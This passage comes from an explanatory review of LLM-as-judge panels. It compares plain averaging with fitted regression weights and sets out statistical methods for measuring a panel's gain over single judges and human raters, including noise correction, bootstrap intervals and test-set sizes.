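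The experiments don't show exactly where fitted weights start to outperform the mean, because there are no results for the mean with small samples. For seven judges and the errors in the first table, the break-even formula gives a rough estimate that ridge overtakes the rescaled mean at about 27 items on LLMBar and 75 on SummEval. Rounding alone could put the SummEval figure anywhere from about 60 to 100, and the true number is probably higher because summaries of the same article are related. No break-even point can be calculated for RewardBench or Arena100K, where ridge had no measurable advantage.

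### Dividing the labels

For a moderate number of labels, Zhu and colleagues suggest using a quarter of them to rank the judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose among the fitted candidates. The exact division hardly matters, since the squared error changed by no more than 0.002 when they tried four divisions of the same total on each benchmark.

Choosing among many candidate methods can increase error. On RewardBench and Arena100K, the combination with the lowest validation error had test errors of 0.023 and 0.232, slightly worse than the calibrated mean's 0.022 and 0.231. In the small-sample experiment, Zhu and colleagues also let cross-validation choose the judges, the panel size and the method. With 64 labels, this did worse than the fixed method on all four benchmarks. When labels are scarce, it is therefore better to choose one method in advance than to try dozens and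 keep the one that appears best.

A cautious version switched from the fixed method only if an alternative was better by more than the uncertainty in both estimates. With 64 labels, it did better than unrestricted choice every time, but it beat the fixed method only on LLMBar, by 0.0001.

Leaving out judges didn't help the simple methods. The chosen combinations contained between six and seven judges on average, and always using all seven did as well or very slightly better. This supports keeping weak judges in a regression when there are hundreds of calibration items. It provides little evidence about small calibration sets or panels much larger than seven judges.

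### Going beyond linear weights

A weighted sum assumes that a change in one judge's score has the same effect whatever the other judges' scores are. This would be wrong if, for example, a high style score were a good sign only when another judge had found no factual errors. Statisticians call this an interaction.

The most flexible alternative in the study is a lookup table. For each item, it predicts the average human label of the calibration items that received the same combination of judge outputs, adjusted slightly towards the overall average. A table can represent any interaction, but it needs an enormous amount of data. Seven judges scoring from 1 to 5 can produce $5^7 = 78{,}125$ combinations, and a calibration set of 800 can contain only a small fraction of them. For a combination missing from the calibration set, the table predicts the overall average.

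Zhu and colleagues made 20 comparisons between the table and the simple methods, covering every calibration size. The simple methods had lower average error in 16, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. The table had lower error in three of the four comparisons on Arena100K, by at most 0.0023. The table did best with only two to four judges. On SummEval, a table using all seven judges had a squared error of 0.059, compared with 0.043 for ridge.

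A less extreme alternative is to add the products of pairs of judges' scores to the regression. This lets the regression represent interactions between two judges, but with seven judges it adds 21 weights. At the largest calibration sizes, these regressions were no better than ordinary ones on any benchmark and were up to 0.0024 worse.

More labels might have helped the table, but probably not by much. Zhu and colleagues also used the test labels to pick the best table and the best simple method, which removes the difficulty of choosing between candidates, and the table still had no material advantage on any benchmark.

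Simulations confirmed that the table works when interactions are strong. In one, the correct label depended on whether exactly one of two signals was positive, a rule that no weighted sum can represent. With 3,000 labels, the table had a squared error of 0.117 and ridge had 0.203. In another, the label depended jointly on six judges' verdicts. The table's error fell from 0.224 with 16 labels to 0.061 with 512, by which point every combination in the test set had appeared in the calibration set. On the real benchmarks, the choice between equal and unequal weights mattered most, and further complexity barely helped.

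### Ten judges with different rubrics

In each panel above, several models answered the same question. In the experiment by Sprejer and colleagues, each of the ten judges scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or creativity. This should favour fitted weights, since people are unlikely to care equally about all ten qualities.

The "human" ratings, however, came from a language model playing 14 characters. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular. That model may make the same errors as the judges, which would inflate the measured agreement.

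The best single judge had an $R^2$ of 0.353, compared with 0.498 for the mean of the judges' scores. The one-predictor regression, presumably on that mean, reached 0.544. It could correct the scale of the scores but couldn't change the judges' relative weights.

The study therefore has no result for a linear regression with ten weights. Such a regression would probably have an $R^2$ between 0.544 and 0.575, because the rescaled mean is a special case of the regression, and the regression is a special case of the model with a separate curve for each judge, which reached 0.575. With 1,600 training examples, estimation error would be small. If the regression reached 0.575, it would need about 135 ratings to match the rescaled mean.

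The neural network reached 0.578, only 0.003 more than the separate curves. Because the network can represent interactions between judges and the curves can't, this small gain suggests that interactions mattered little here too. Sprejer and colleagues describe the learned models as about 15% better than simple averaging, but the network is only about 6% better than an average whose scale has also been fitted.

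Noise in the ratings limited every method. Each answer's rating came from one of the 14 characters, chosen at random. When Sprejer and colleagues used the average of all 14 as the target, the $R^2$ of the separate-curves model rose from 0.575 to 0.695 with the same judges' scores. For individual characters, $R^2$ ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. An $R^2$ from a study with one rater per item therefore isn't comparable with an $R^2$ from a study that averaged many raters.

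### Distorted judges and distorted labels

Sprejer and colleagues also tested what happens when judges use their scales badly. They bunched judges' scores at the bottom, middle or top of the scale, or shifted them all up or down, without changing how each judge ranked the answers. The mean's $R^2$ dropped by as much as 40%, while the learned models' results stayed nearly the same.

This is weaker evidence for learned weights than it appears. The mean used a fixed rule for converting scores to the rating scale, so even a constant shift in the scores hurt its results. Standardising the scores would have removed the shifts without any labels, and a one-predictor regression would have corrected the mean's scale. The learned models' advantage also depends on later scores having the same distortion as the calibration scores. If a judge becomes harsher after the weights are frozen, a regression's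 predictions will shift by that judge's weight times the change in its score.

Distorted ratings affected the learned models much more. The researchers altered some of the training ratings. Random noise had little effect, and $R^2$ stayed above 0.50 with 30% of the ratings altered. But when half of the ratings were shifted by up to two points, or compressed from a 0–10 range into 2–8, $R^2$ fell below 0.40.

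Averaging the judges' scores avoids this problem because it uses no human labels. For a linear regression, the problem may mostly affect the scale of the predictions. If raters are uniformly generous, the regression learns a constant that is too high, and if they avoid extreme ratings, it learns weights that are too small. Neither error changes the expected order of the items. Sprejer and colleagues didn't measure rank correlation, so their results don't show how much the ordering worsened.

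### Where combining judges added little

Averaging doesn't always improve on the best judge, and three studies that never fitted weights help to explain why.

In *Debatable Intelligence*, combining judges helped the weak ones but not the strong ones. The paper used 631 debate speeches, each rated by 15 people, so the human averages are unusually reliable. The weak judges (GPT-4.1-nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) had a Kendall's tau between 0.1 and 0.5 with these averages, while the strong judges all had a tau above 0.5.

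Some of the weak judges' gain may come from how the study scored unreadable replies. It recorded them as −1, and GPT-4.1-nano was among the models that produced them. Combining GPT-4.1-nano with two other judges would have reduced the effect of these false scores.

The strong judges gave human speeches about the same scores as people did, but scored speeches generated by older software far too low. Qwen-72B gave speeches from a GPT-2 system an average of about 1.5 out of 5, almost two points below the human average, and other strong judges scored similarly. Averaging couldn't remove this shared error, and a regression would also have difficulty correcting it unless it included the source of each speech as a predictor.

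Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested models against real outcomes instead of ratings. They asked 20 models to compare every possible pair of 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predict which would raise more. For each model, they ranked the projects by number of wins and later compared the ranking with the amounts raised.

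The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 had about 0.71. Standardising the three models' win counts and adding them gave 0.69, and larger panels that included weaker models did worse. Of all the pairs of evaluators, only Gemini with GPT-5 Mini did better than its better member alone, reaching 0.77, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

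These numbers are too imprecise to show that averaging strong models is harmful. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.08. The three-model result is also odd, because the Pearson correlation for a mean of standardised scores can't be lower than the average of its members' correlations, which would be 0.72. Rank correlations can break this rule, but usually not by much. Csaszar and colleagues also used the same outcomes to pick the best of the 20 models and to measure its performance. In a second set of 26 projects, the models' ranking correlated only about 0.54 with their ranking in the first.

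The evidence against adding much weaker evaluators is more convincing. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74, the best human investor's had 0.45, and the average of the two had 0.67. By the formula for the mean of two judges, the two rankings must have correlated at roughly 0.58. The best weight for the investor would then be close to zero, so a regression would only have matched Gemini's 0.74. Thirty outcomes are enough to show that one evaluator is much worse than another, but too few to estimate weights for 20 models.

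Rahmani and colleagues found that averaging can help even when one judge is very weak. In 2024 they tested three small models on 4,423 human relevance labels for search results.

| Judge | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.188 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.245 | 0.467 |
| Mean of the three | 0.250 | 0.483 |
| GPT-4o, asked to explain its ratings | 0.252 | 0.470 |

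The mean was slightly better than Llama and about as good as GPT-4o. Averaging also helped with a single model. Averaging Llama's scores from three different prompts gave an alpha of 0.489, compared with 0.448 for the best of those prompts. Repeating one prompt, by contrast, tends to reproduce the same errors.

Rahmani and colleagues didn't try fitting weights, although their dataset had another 7,263 labelled results they could have used. A regression would probably have given Mistral little weight because it was so weak. They included a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned on those labels. Its alpha was 0.407, below the mean of the three models that weren't fine-tuned, whereas fine-tuning had been the strongest method on radiology reports.

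### Panels compared with groups of people

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared GPT judges with 36 people. Averaging the ratings of more people substantially raised their correlation with the whole group's average, but averaging several LLM judges brought only modest gains. The study suggests that the models were less independent of one another than the people were. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the group's average better than those of 29 of the 36 people, and about as well as the mean of two randomly chosen people.

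*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the limit of averaging using angles between sets of scores, where a smaller angle means closer agreement. Averaging five judges instead of one brought the scores 7.6 to 9.5 degrees closer to the human ratings. But the mean was also approaching the direction that the judges' scores had in common, and adding more judges of the same kind would move it further toward that shared direction rather than toward the human ratings. For two of the three rubrics, the shared direction was about 65 degrees from the human ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 if the scores are centred.

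The study also shows that comparing judges with people can mislead when the two are measured against different targets. The five-judge mean appeared to do better than a person on all three rubrics when it was compared with the average of three human raters and the person was compared with only one other rater. This favored the judges because the average of three raters is less noisy than one rater. When both were compared with the same average of two raters, the person did better on the two more subjective rubrics.

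Essay scoring has the same problem of judges agreeing more with one another than with people. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which LLMs agreed with one another more than human raters did, or more than the LLMs agreed with people. It also describes a study in which an ensemble wasn't enough to remove bias, but combining two models with opposite biases improved the results.

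Baumartz and colleagues tested 15 open models and 523 combinations of models and prompts on 631 German students' answers, which people had rated on up to 103 criteria. On 91 criteria, replacing one human rater with the best combination maintained or improved agreement among the raters. These were single judges selected from many, so the result doesn't show whether averaging or fitted weights would do better. It does suggest that an LLM can be a workable substitute for one rater when the model and prompt are chosen for each criterion. Someone scoring essays could first check how much the judges differ. Sunkavalli's 12 judges of Brazilian essays all had similar correlations with human scores, so there is good reason to expect the mean to do well there.

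### When fitted weights helped

In the experiments that tested both methods on the same judges, fitted weights tended to beat the mean when the best single judge did, and not otherwise. On LLMBar and SummEval, both the best judge and ridge beat the mean. On RewardBench and Arena100K, the mean beat the best judge, and ridge did not improve on the mean. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, linear regression also beat the mean on the four tasks where the best judge did, and did worse than the mean on the other two.

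A regression can put all its weight on one judge, so with enough labels it should do at least as well as the best judge. It is therefore almost inevitable that the regression beats the mean when the best judge does. The results are more informative where the mean was already ahead of every judge. There, learning the weights added nothing in these experiments and only a little on the radiology reports. Chance may also make this pattern look neater than it is, because if the mean happens to do badly on a set of test items, both the best judge and the regression will appear to beat it.

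When the judges answer the same question about equally well, the mean is therefore hard to improve on. When some are much better than others, fitted weights can recover information that the mean loses. Fitted weights can also help when judges measure different qualities, even if the mean beats each of them. In the ten-judge experiment, the mean had a much higher $R^2$ than the best single judge, but learning how to use each score still raised $R^2$ by about 0.03 over the scale-corrected mean. The ratings depended on more than one quality, and some qualities mattered more than others.

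## Measuring the gain over the best single judge

A panel's reported gain over the best single judge depends on which judge is chosen as the best, and this choice can change the gain more than the method of combining scores does. In the running example, the mean of judges A, B and C has a correlation of 0.636 with human ratings. That is 0.336 higher than C's correlation, 0.153 higher than the average judge's and 0.036 higher than A's. All three differences are correct, but someone who could use A alone needs the last one.

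### Choosing the baseline

The average judge is the easiest baseline to beat, because the algebra of averaging almost guarantees a gain over it.

Choosing the single judge in advance, for example by picking a well-known model, keeps the comparison unbiased, but that judge may be poor at the task. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether summaries were grounded in their sources and one of the weakest judges of whether they were complete. A panel compared only with Sonnet could therefore appear to add nothing on the first task and a great deal on the second.

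The fairest baseline for a regression is the judge that agrees best with human ratings on the calibration set, because both methods then use the same labels. If the calibration set is small, this will sometimes be the wrong judge. The comparison should include that error, since anyone choosing a judge from those labels would make it too. Averaging needs no labels, so for someone who has none, the baseline is a judge chosen by reputation.

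The best judge on the test set is too strong a baseline, because researchers pick it after seeing the results. Suppose several judges all have a true correlation of 0.60 with human ratings and every pair of judges correlates at 0.70. On any one test set, some will correlate better with the ratings than others by chance. The table shows the average correlation of the highest-scoring judge, assuming normally distributed scores.

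| Number of judges | 100 test items | 400 test items | 1,600 test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.635 | 0.618 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.649 | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| 10 | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.616 |

The mean of five such judges has a true correlation of 0.688, which is 0.088 higher than any one of them. If the baseline is whichever judge correlated best on the same 100 test items, the expected measured gain is 0.039. Bologna and colleagues chose their baseline this way for the radiology reports, and Kohli did the same for the nine-judge panel, so both comparisons slightly understate the gain from using a panel.

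Hindsight can also favour the panel. Seven judges can form 120 panels of two or more, and the panel that scores best on the test set will look better than it is. Researchers can show how much hindsight matters by reporting results with and without it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports both results for thresholds chosen with hindsight and cross-fitted results, for which the researchers chose the thresholds on other items. It also reports the accuracy of a three-model jury minus that of the most accurate judge, and marks the cases where the jury was clearly worse.

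### What the 2024 panel beat

Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, which wasn't a member. They also published every member's results, so we can calculate the panel's gain over other baselines. We measure the gain as the difference in Cohen's kappa for the three question-answering datasets and in Pearson correlation for Chatbot Arena.

| Panel's gain over | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Chatbot Arena |
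|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.136 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.100 |
| The average member | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.056 |
| The best member, picked with hindsight | 0.014 | 0.004 | −0.006 | 0.034 |

GPT-4 was a weak judge on these tasks, partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. That would cut the panel's lead over GPT-4 from 0.136 to 0.038.

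The Arena result is also weaker than it looks, because the published correlations are consistent with a ranking of only nine models, in which the panel ordered 32 of the 36 pairs correctly and Claude 3 Haiku ordered 31. The panel cost much less than GPT-4, but Haiku alone would have cost even less. The study is good evidence that three small models could replace GPT-4 as a judge in 2024, but it doesn't show convincingly that the panel judged better than its best member.

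### Sampling one judge several times

A panel of three judges makes three times as many calls as one judge, so it should also be compared with a single judge that scores every item three times. Part of a panel's gain may come from averaging out random noise, and averaging repeated scores from one model can do that too.

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much repeated sampling helps. They used 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and an example counted as right only if the correct answer's average score was higher than each of the others. Costs in the table are relative to the cost of sampling GPT-5.4 once per answer.

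| Judge | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, eight samples | Cost of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Smaller models gained more, and three samples were enough for about 70% of the gain. Eight samples cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges once for reading the prompt. When a panel uses several providers, each one charges for the prompt separately.

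Much of the improvement came from breaking ties. With one sample, GPT-5.4 gave two or more answers the same top score in 20.4% of examples, and each of these ties counted as wrong. With eight samples, ties fell to 4.5%. If a tie earned between a quarter and half credit, as it might with random tie-breaking, the gain of 9.8 points would shrink to between 2 and 6 points. Ties don't count as failures in a correlation, so repeated sampling may improve it less than these accuracies suggest.

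The benefit also depends on how much a judge's scores vary between runs, and the scores of Tiwari's LLaMA judge barely varied. Lail and Markham set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 1. Even at a temperature of 0, GPT-5.4's outputs weren't fully repeatable, so taking eight samples still raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%.

### What a mixed panel adds

The formula for the mean's validity also applies to repeated runs of one judge, with the correlation between runs replacing the correlation between judges. If two runs of judge A correlate at 0.97, averaging three runs raises its validity only from 0.600 to 0.606, clearly below the 0.636 of the mixed panel of A, B and C. If the runs correlate at 0.85, averaging three gives 0.632, almost as good as the panel. Three runs of A match the panel when the correlation between runs is about 0.84.

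A's validity can't exceed 0.609 in the first case or 0.651 in the second, however many times A runs. A mixed panel can also reduce the mistakes that A makes every time, if its members make different ones. The two methods can be combined by sampling each panel member repeatedly.

In their closest test of mixing judges, Lail and Markham blended scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, with eight samples from each. The blend reached 83.2% on the examples used to tune it, apparently better than the 81.5% from GPT-5.4 alone, but 80.2% on about 340 held-out examples. With so few examples, the margin of error was 4.2 points, so the blend could be somewhat better or worse than GPT-5.4. The two models also come from the same family and probably share many mistakes. The result is a good warning about in-sample gains but weak evidence about panels from different providers.

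Evidence from related tasks is mixed. Li and colleagues cite work in which selecting answers to reasoning problems by agreement across models worked better than resampling one model. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested a model that reads several candidate answers before giving its own. On one dataset, the measured gain differed by 8.3 percentage points depending on whether the control was one candidate or the same candidate repeated. An experiment with judges should therefore compare the panel with both the best judge sampled once and the best judge sampled as many times as the panel has members.

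Improving the prompt can cost less than either kind of averaging. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the prompt about what mattered for each type of question, such as factual accuracy. This raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 points with one sample and 2.1 points with eight, at almost no extra cost.

Rated examples in the prompt can help as well. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared single judges that saw four such examples with an ensemble of several models and prompts. On summaries, GPT-4o-mini with examples correlated with human ratings at 0.60, and the ensemble at 0.58. The best single judge with examples beat the full ensemble on four of five datasets, though it was picked after the results were known.

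### Noise in the human ratings

Even a perfect judge can't correlate perfectly with noisy ratings. Suppose a person's rating is $y = t + e$, where $t$ is the rating that the average of a very large group would give and $e$ is independent noise. The reliability $R$ is the share of the variance in $y$ that comes from $t$. Noise doesn't change a judge's covariance with the ratings, but it increases their standard deviation, so

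$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.65 is measured as $0.65 \times 0.707 = 0.46$, and even a perfect judge would reach only 0.71. Gains shrink by the same factor, so a true improvement of 0.02 is measured as 0.014.

Averaging $m$ people's ratings raises the reliability to

$$R_m = \frac{mR}{1+(m-1)R}.$$

Three raters with a reliability of 0.5 each have a combined reliability of 0.75, which raises the judge's observed correlation to 0.56 even though the judge is unchanged.

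The correlation between two people's ratings estimates the reliability of one person's ratings. In the datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected, this correlation ranged from 0.41 for the quality of prompts to 0.77 for features of skin lesions. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.47 on the prompts and 0.67 on the lesions, but the prompts had about two raters each and the lesions had six. If GPT-4o's correlations are with the raters' average, correcting for noise in the ratings gives roughly 0.60 and 0.69, so that noise accounts for more than half of the apparent difference between the tasks.

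Noisy human ratings also make the judges appear to share more errors than they do. On MNLI, Li and colleagues found that 32 judges' departures from the human reference were as varied as those of 4.24 people when the reference used 100 labels per item, but only 3.35 people when it used five.

The correction treats all disagreement between people as noise, which isn't always right. When people have legitimate differences of opinion, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, recommend comparing a judge with one rater at a time and averaging the results. Comparing judges with the majority vote instead can reverse their ranking. Suppose 55% of people call each of six comments harmful, and 5% call each of four others harmful. A judge that always answers "harmless" agrees with a random person 65% of the time, and one that always answers "harmful" agrees 35%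 of the time. With the majority vote, the first judge agrees 40% of the time and the second 60%.

Averaging the human raters' numerical ratings is safer. A method's mean squared error against individual raters equals its squared error against their average plus the variance among the raters. That variance is the same for every method, so averaging the ratings doesn't change the difference in squared error between two methods.

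### Comparing a panel with a person

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* found that a panel can seem better than a person when the two are measured against different targets. It used 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer on task quality, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The task quality rubric had checkable requirements, while the other two were more subjective.

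On task quality, the five judges' average correlation with individual raters was 0.418, lower than the 0.474 correlation between two raters. The judges' average correlation with the mean of the three raters was higher, at 0.519. The reliability formula accounts for the whole difference, since averaging three raters who correlate at 0.474 should raise 0.418 to 0.519.

To compare a human rater and the judges against the same scores, the study held out one of the three raters and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two. The table converts the study's angles to correlations.

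| Rubric | One judge | Mean of five judges | One person, same target | One person with another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The panel's correlations are higher than those in the last column on every rubric, but they exceed one person's correlation with the same target only on task quality. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives correlations of about 0.40 and 0.43 on the two subjective rubrics, still slightly below one person's. Comparing the panel with one person also favors the judges, because the panel's score is an average of five judges' scores.

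Calderon and colleagues' test also uses matched targets. They leave out one person at a time and check, item by item, whether the LLM or that person is closer to the remaining raters. They then use a paired test to compare how often each is at least as close as the other, giving the LLM an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 because it is cheaper. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people. Because of the allowance, passing doesn't show that the LLM is as good as a person.

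Closeness depends on scale as well as order. On summaries, Mistral 7B was at least as close as a person 62% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, even though Mistral 7B's correlation with human ratings was lower (0.12 versus 0.54).

That test works best when the same people rate all the items. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't need them to. It repeatedly resamples items and some of their human ratings, replaces one of the ratings with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement among the ratings falls by more than an allowed margin. About 100 items were often enough, and LLMs passed in about half of the settings with real data.

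### How many raters a judge is worth

Resnick and colleagues measure a judge's quality by its *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of people whose combined ratings would do as well. They estimate it by holding out one rater, combining the ratings of one, two, three or more of the others, and measuring how well each combination agrees with the held-out rater. They repeat this for many random choices of raters and plot the average agreement against the number of people combined. The judge's rater equivalence is the number of people at which this curve reaches the judge's agreement with the held-out raters. A value of 1.96 means the judge does as well as a group with two raters on 96% of the items and one on the rest.

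With five ratings per item, the curve can't extend beyond four people. Combining people's ratings poorly makes the human groups look worse and the judge look better, so those ratings should be combined as carefully as the judges' scores. The GPT-5 judge in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* had a rater equivalence of about two.

For correlations, the reliability formula gives a shortcut. If a combination of judges has a correlation of $r$ with the noise-free rating, its rater equivalence is approximately

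$$m = \frac{r^2(1-R)}{R(1-r^2)}.$$

The number of human raters a correlation is equivalent to depends on whether it was measured against noise-free or single ratings. When reliability is 0.5, a correlation of 0.65 with noise-free ratings is equivalent to 0.73 of a rater and a correlation of 0.67 to 0.81, so a gain of 0.02 adds less than a tenth of a rater. But if 0.65 is the correlation with single, noisy ratings, the correlation with noise-free ratings is 0.92, which is equivalent to more than five raters.

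### Testing the difference

The difference between two methods needs its own confidence interval, because the methods make many of the same mistakes. When Lail and Markham added a sentence of guidance to GPT-5.4's prompt, accuracy with one sample rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. The longer prompt was more accurate in more than 99.9% of 2,000 paired resamples, even though each figure had a margin of error of 2.1 points and the two intervals overlapped.

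A paired bootstrap for judges works as follows:

1. Freeze everything chosen on the calibration set, including the best single judge.
2. Draw sources from the test set at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. A source is whatever links related items, such as an article with several summaries. Include every item from each source drawn, and include the items twice if the source comes up twice.
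3. Compute the agreement of both methods on this resample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval to report, alongside the difference on the original test set.

Resampling individual items would make the confidence interval for the gain too narrow if items from the same source tend to have similar errors. With only a handful of sources, the interval is unreliable however many items there are.

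This interval applies to one set of frozen weights, so it doesn't include how much the result would change with a different calibration set. Including that uncertainty requires resampling the calibration sources as well, then picking the best judge and refitting the regression for each resample.

When there are too few labels for a separate test set, nested cross-validation can use every item for both fitting and testing, though never at the same time. With 150 labels, the sources can be divided into five groups of about 30 items. Each group is set aside in turn, and the other 120 items are used for everything that depends on labels, including picking the best single judge. The ridge penalty is chosen by a second round of cross-validation within those 120, and the regression is then refit on all of them and used to score the 30 items set aside.

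The inner round is necessary because the lowest error among many candidate penalties is partly luck, so reporting it as the final result would be another case of hindsight. It is safest to compute the difference in correlation within each group and average the five results, because each group's predictions come from a different equation. Repeating the process with new random splits makes the average steadier, but the spread across repeats isn't a confidence interval, because every repeat uses the same 150 labels.

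### How large the test set must be

Suppose a baseline has a true correlation of 0.63 with human ratings and a new method has 0.65. The number of test items needed to detect this gain of 0.02 depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the two methods' scores. For normally distributed scores and a large test set of $n$ independent items, the variance of the difference between the two observed correlations is approximately $V/n$, where

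$$V = (1-r_1^2)^2 + (1-r_2^2)^2 - 2c,$$

$$c = \rho(1-r_1^2-r_2^2) - \tfrac12 r_1 r_2(1-r_1^2-r_2^2-\rho^2).$$

With $\rho = 0.90$, $V$ is 0.114. An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level requires the gain to be 2.8 standard errors, so

$$n = \frac{2.8^2 \times 0.114}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200.$$

| Correlation between the two methods' scores | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
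|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items needed | 4,300 | 2,200 | 1,150 | 700 |

In the running example, the three-judge mean has a correlation of 0.83 with judge A's scores and 0.98 with the regression's predictions. Comparing a panel with its best judge therefore tends to require several times as many items as comparing two ways of weighting the same panel. Testing the two methods on separate sets of items would require about 13,700 items per method.

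Rater noise raises these numbers further. If 0.63 and 0.65 are noise-free correlations and each item has one rating with a reliability of 0.5, the test needs about 6,200 items at $\rho = 0.90$. Three ratings per item would cut that to about 3,600 items but require about 10,700 ratings. When new items are easy to get, raters' time is better spent rating many items once each, as it was for fitting the weights. A few hundred items should still get a second rating, because the reliability can't be estimated without it.

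Most studies of judge panels have much smaller test sets. With 370 independent items, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.03 if the two methods' scores correlate at 0.97, and of about 0.05 if they correlate at 0.90.
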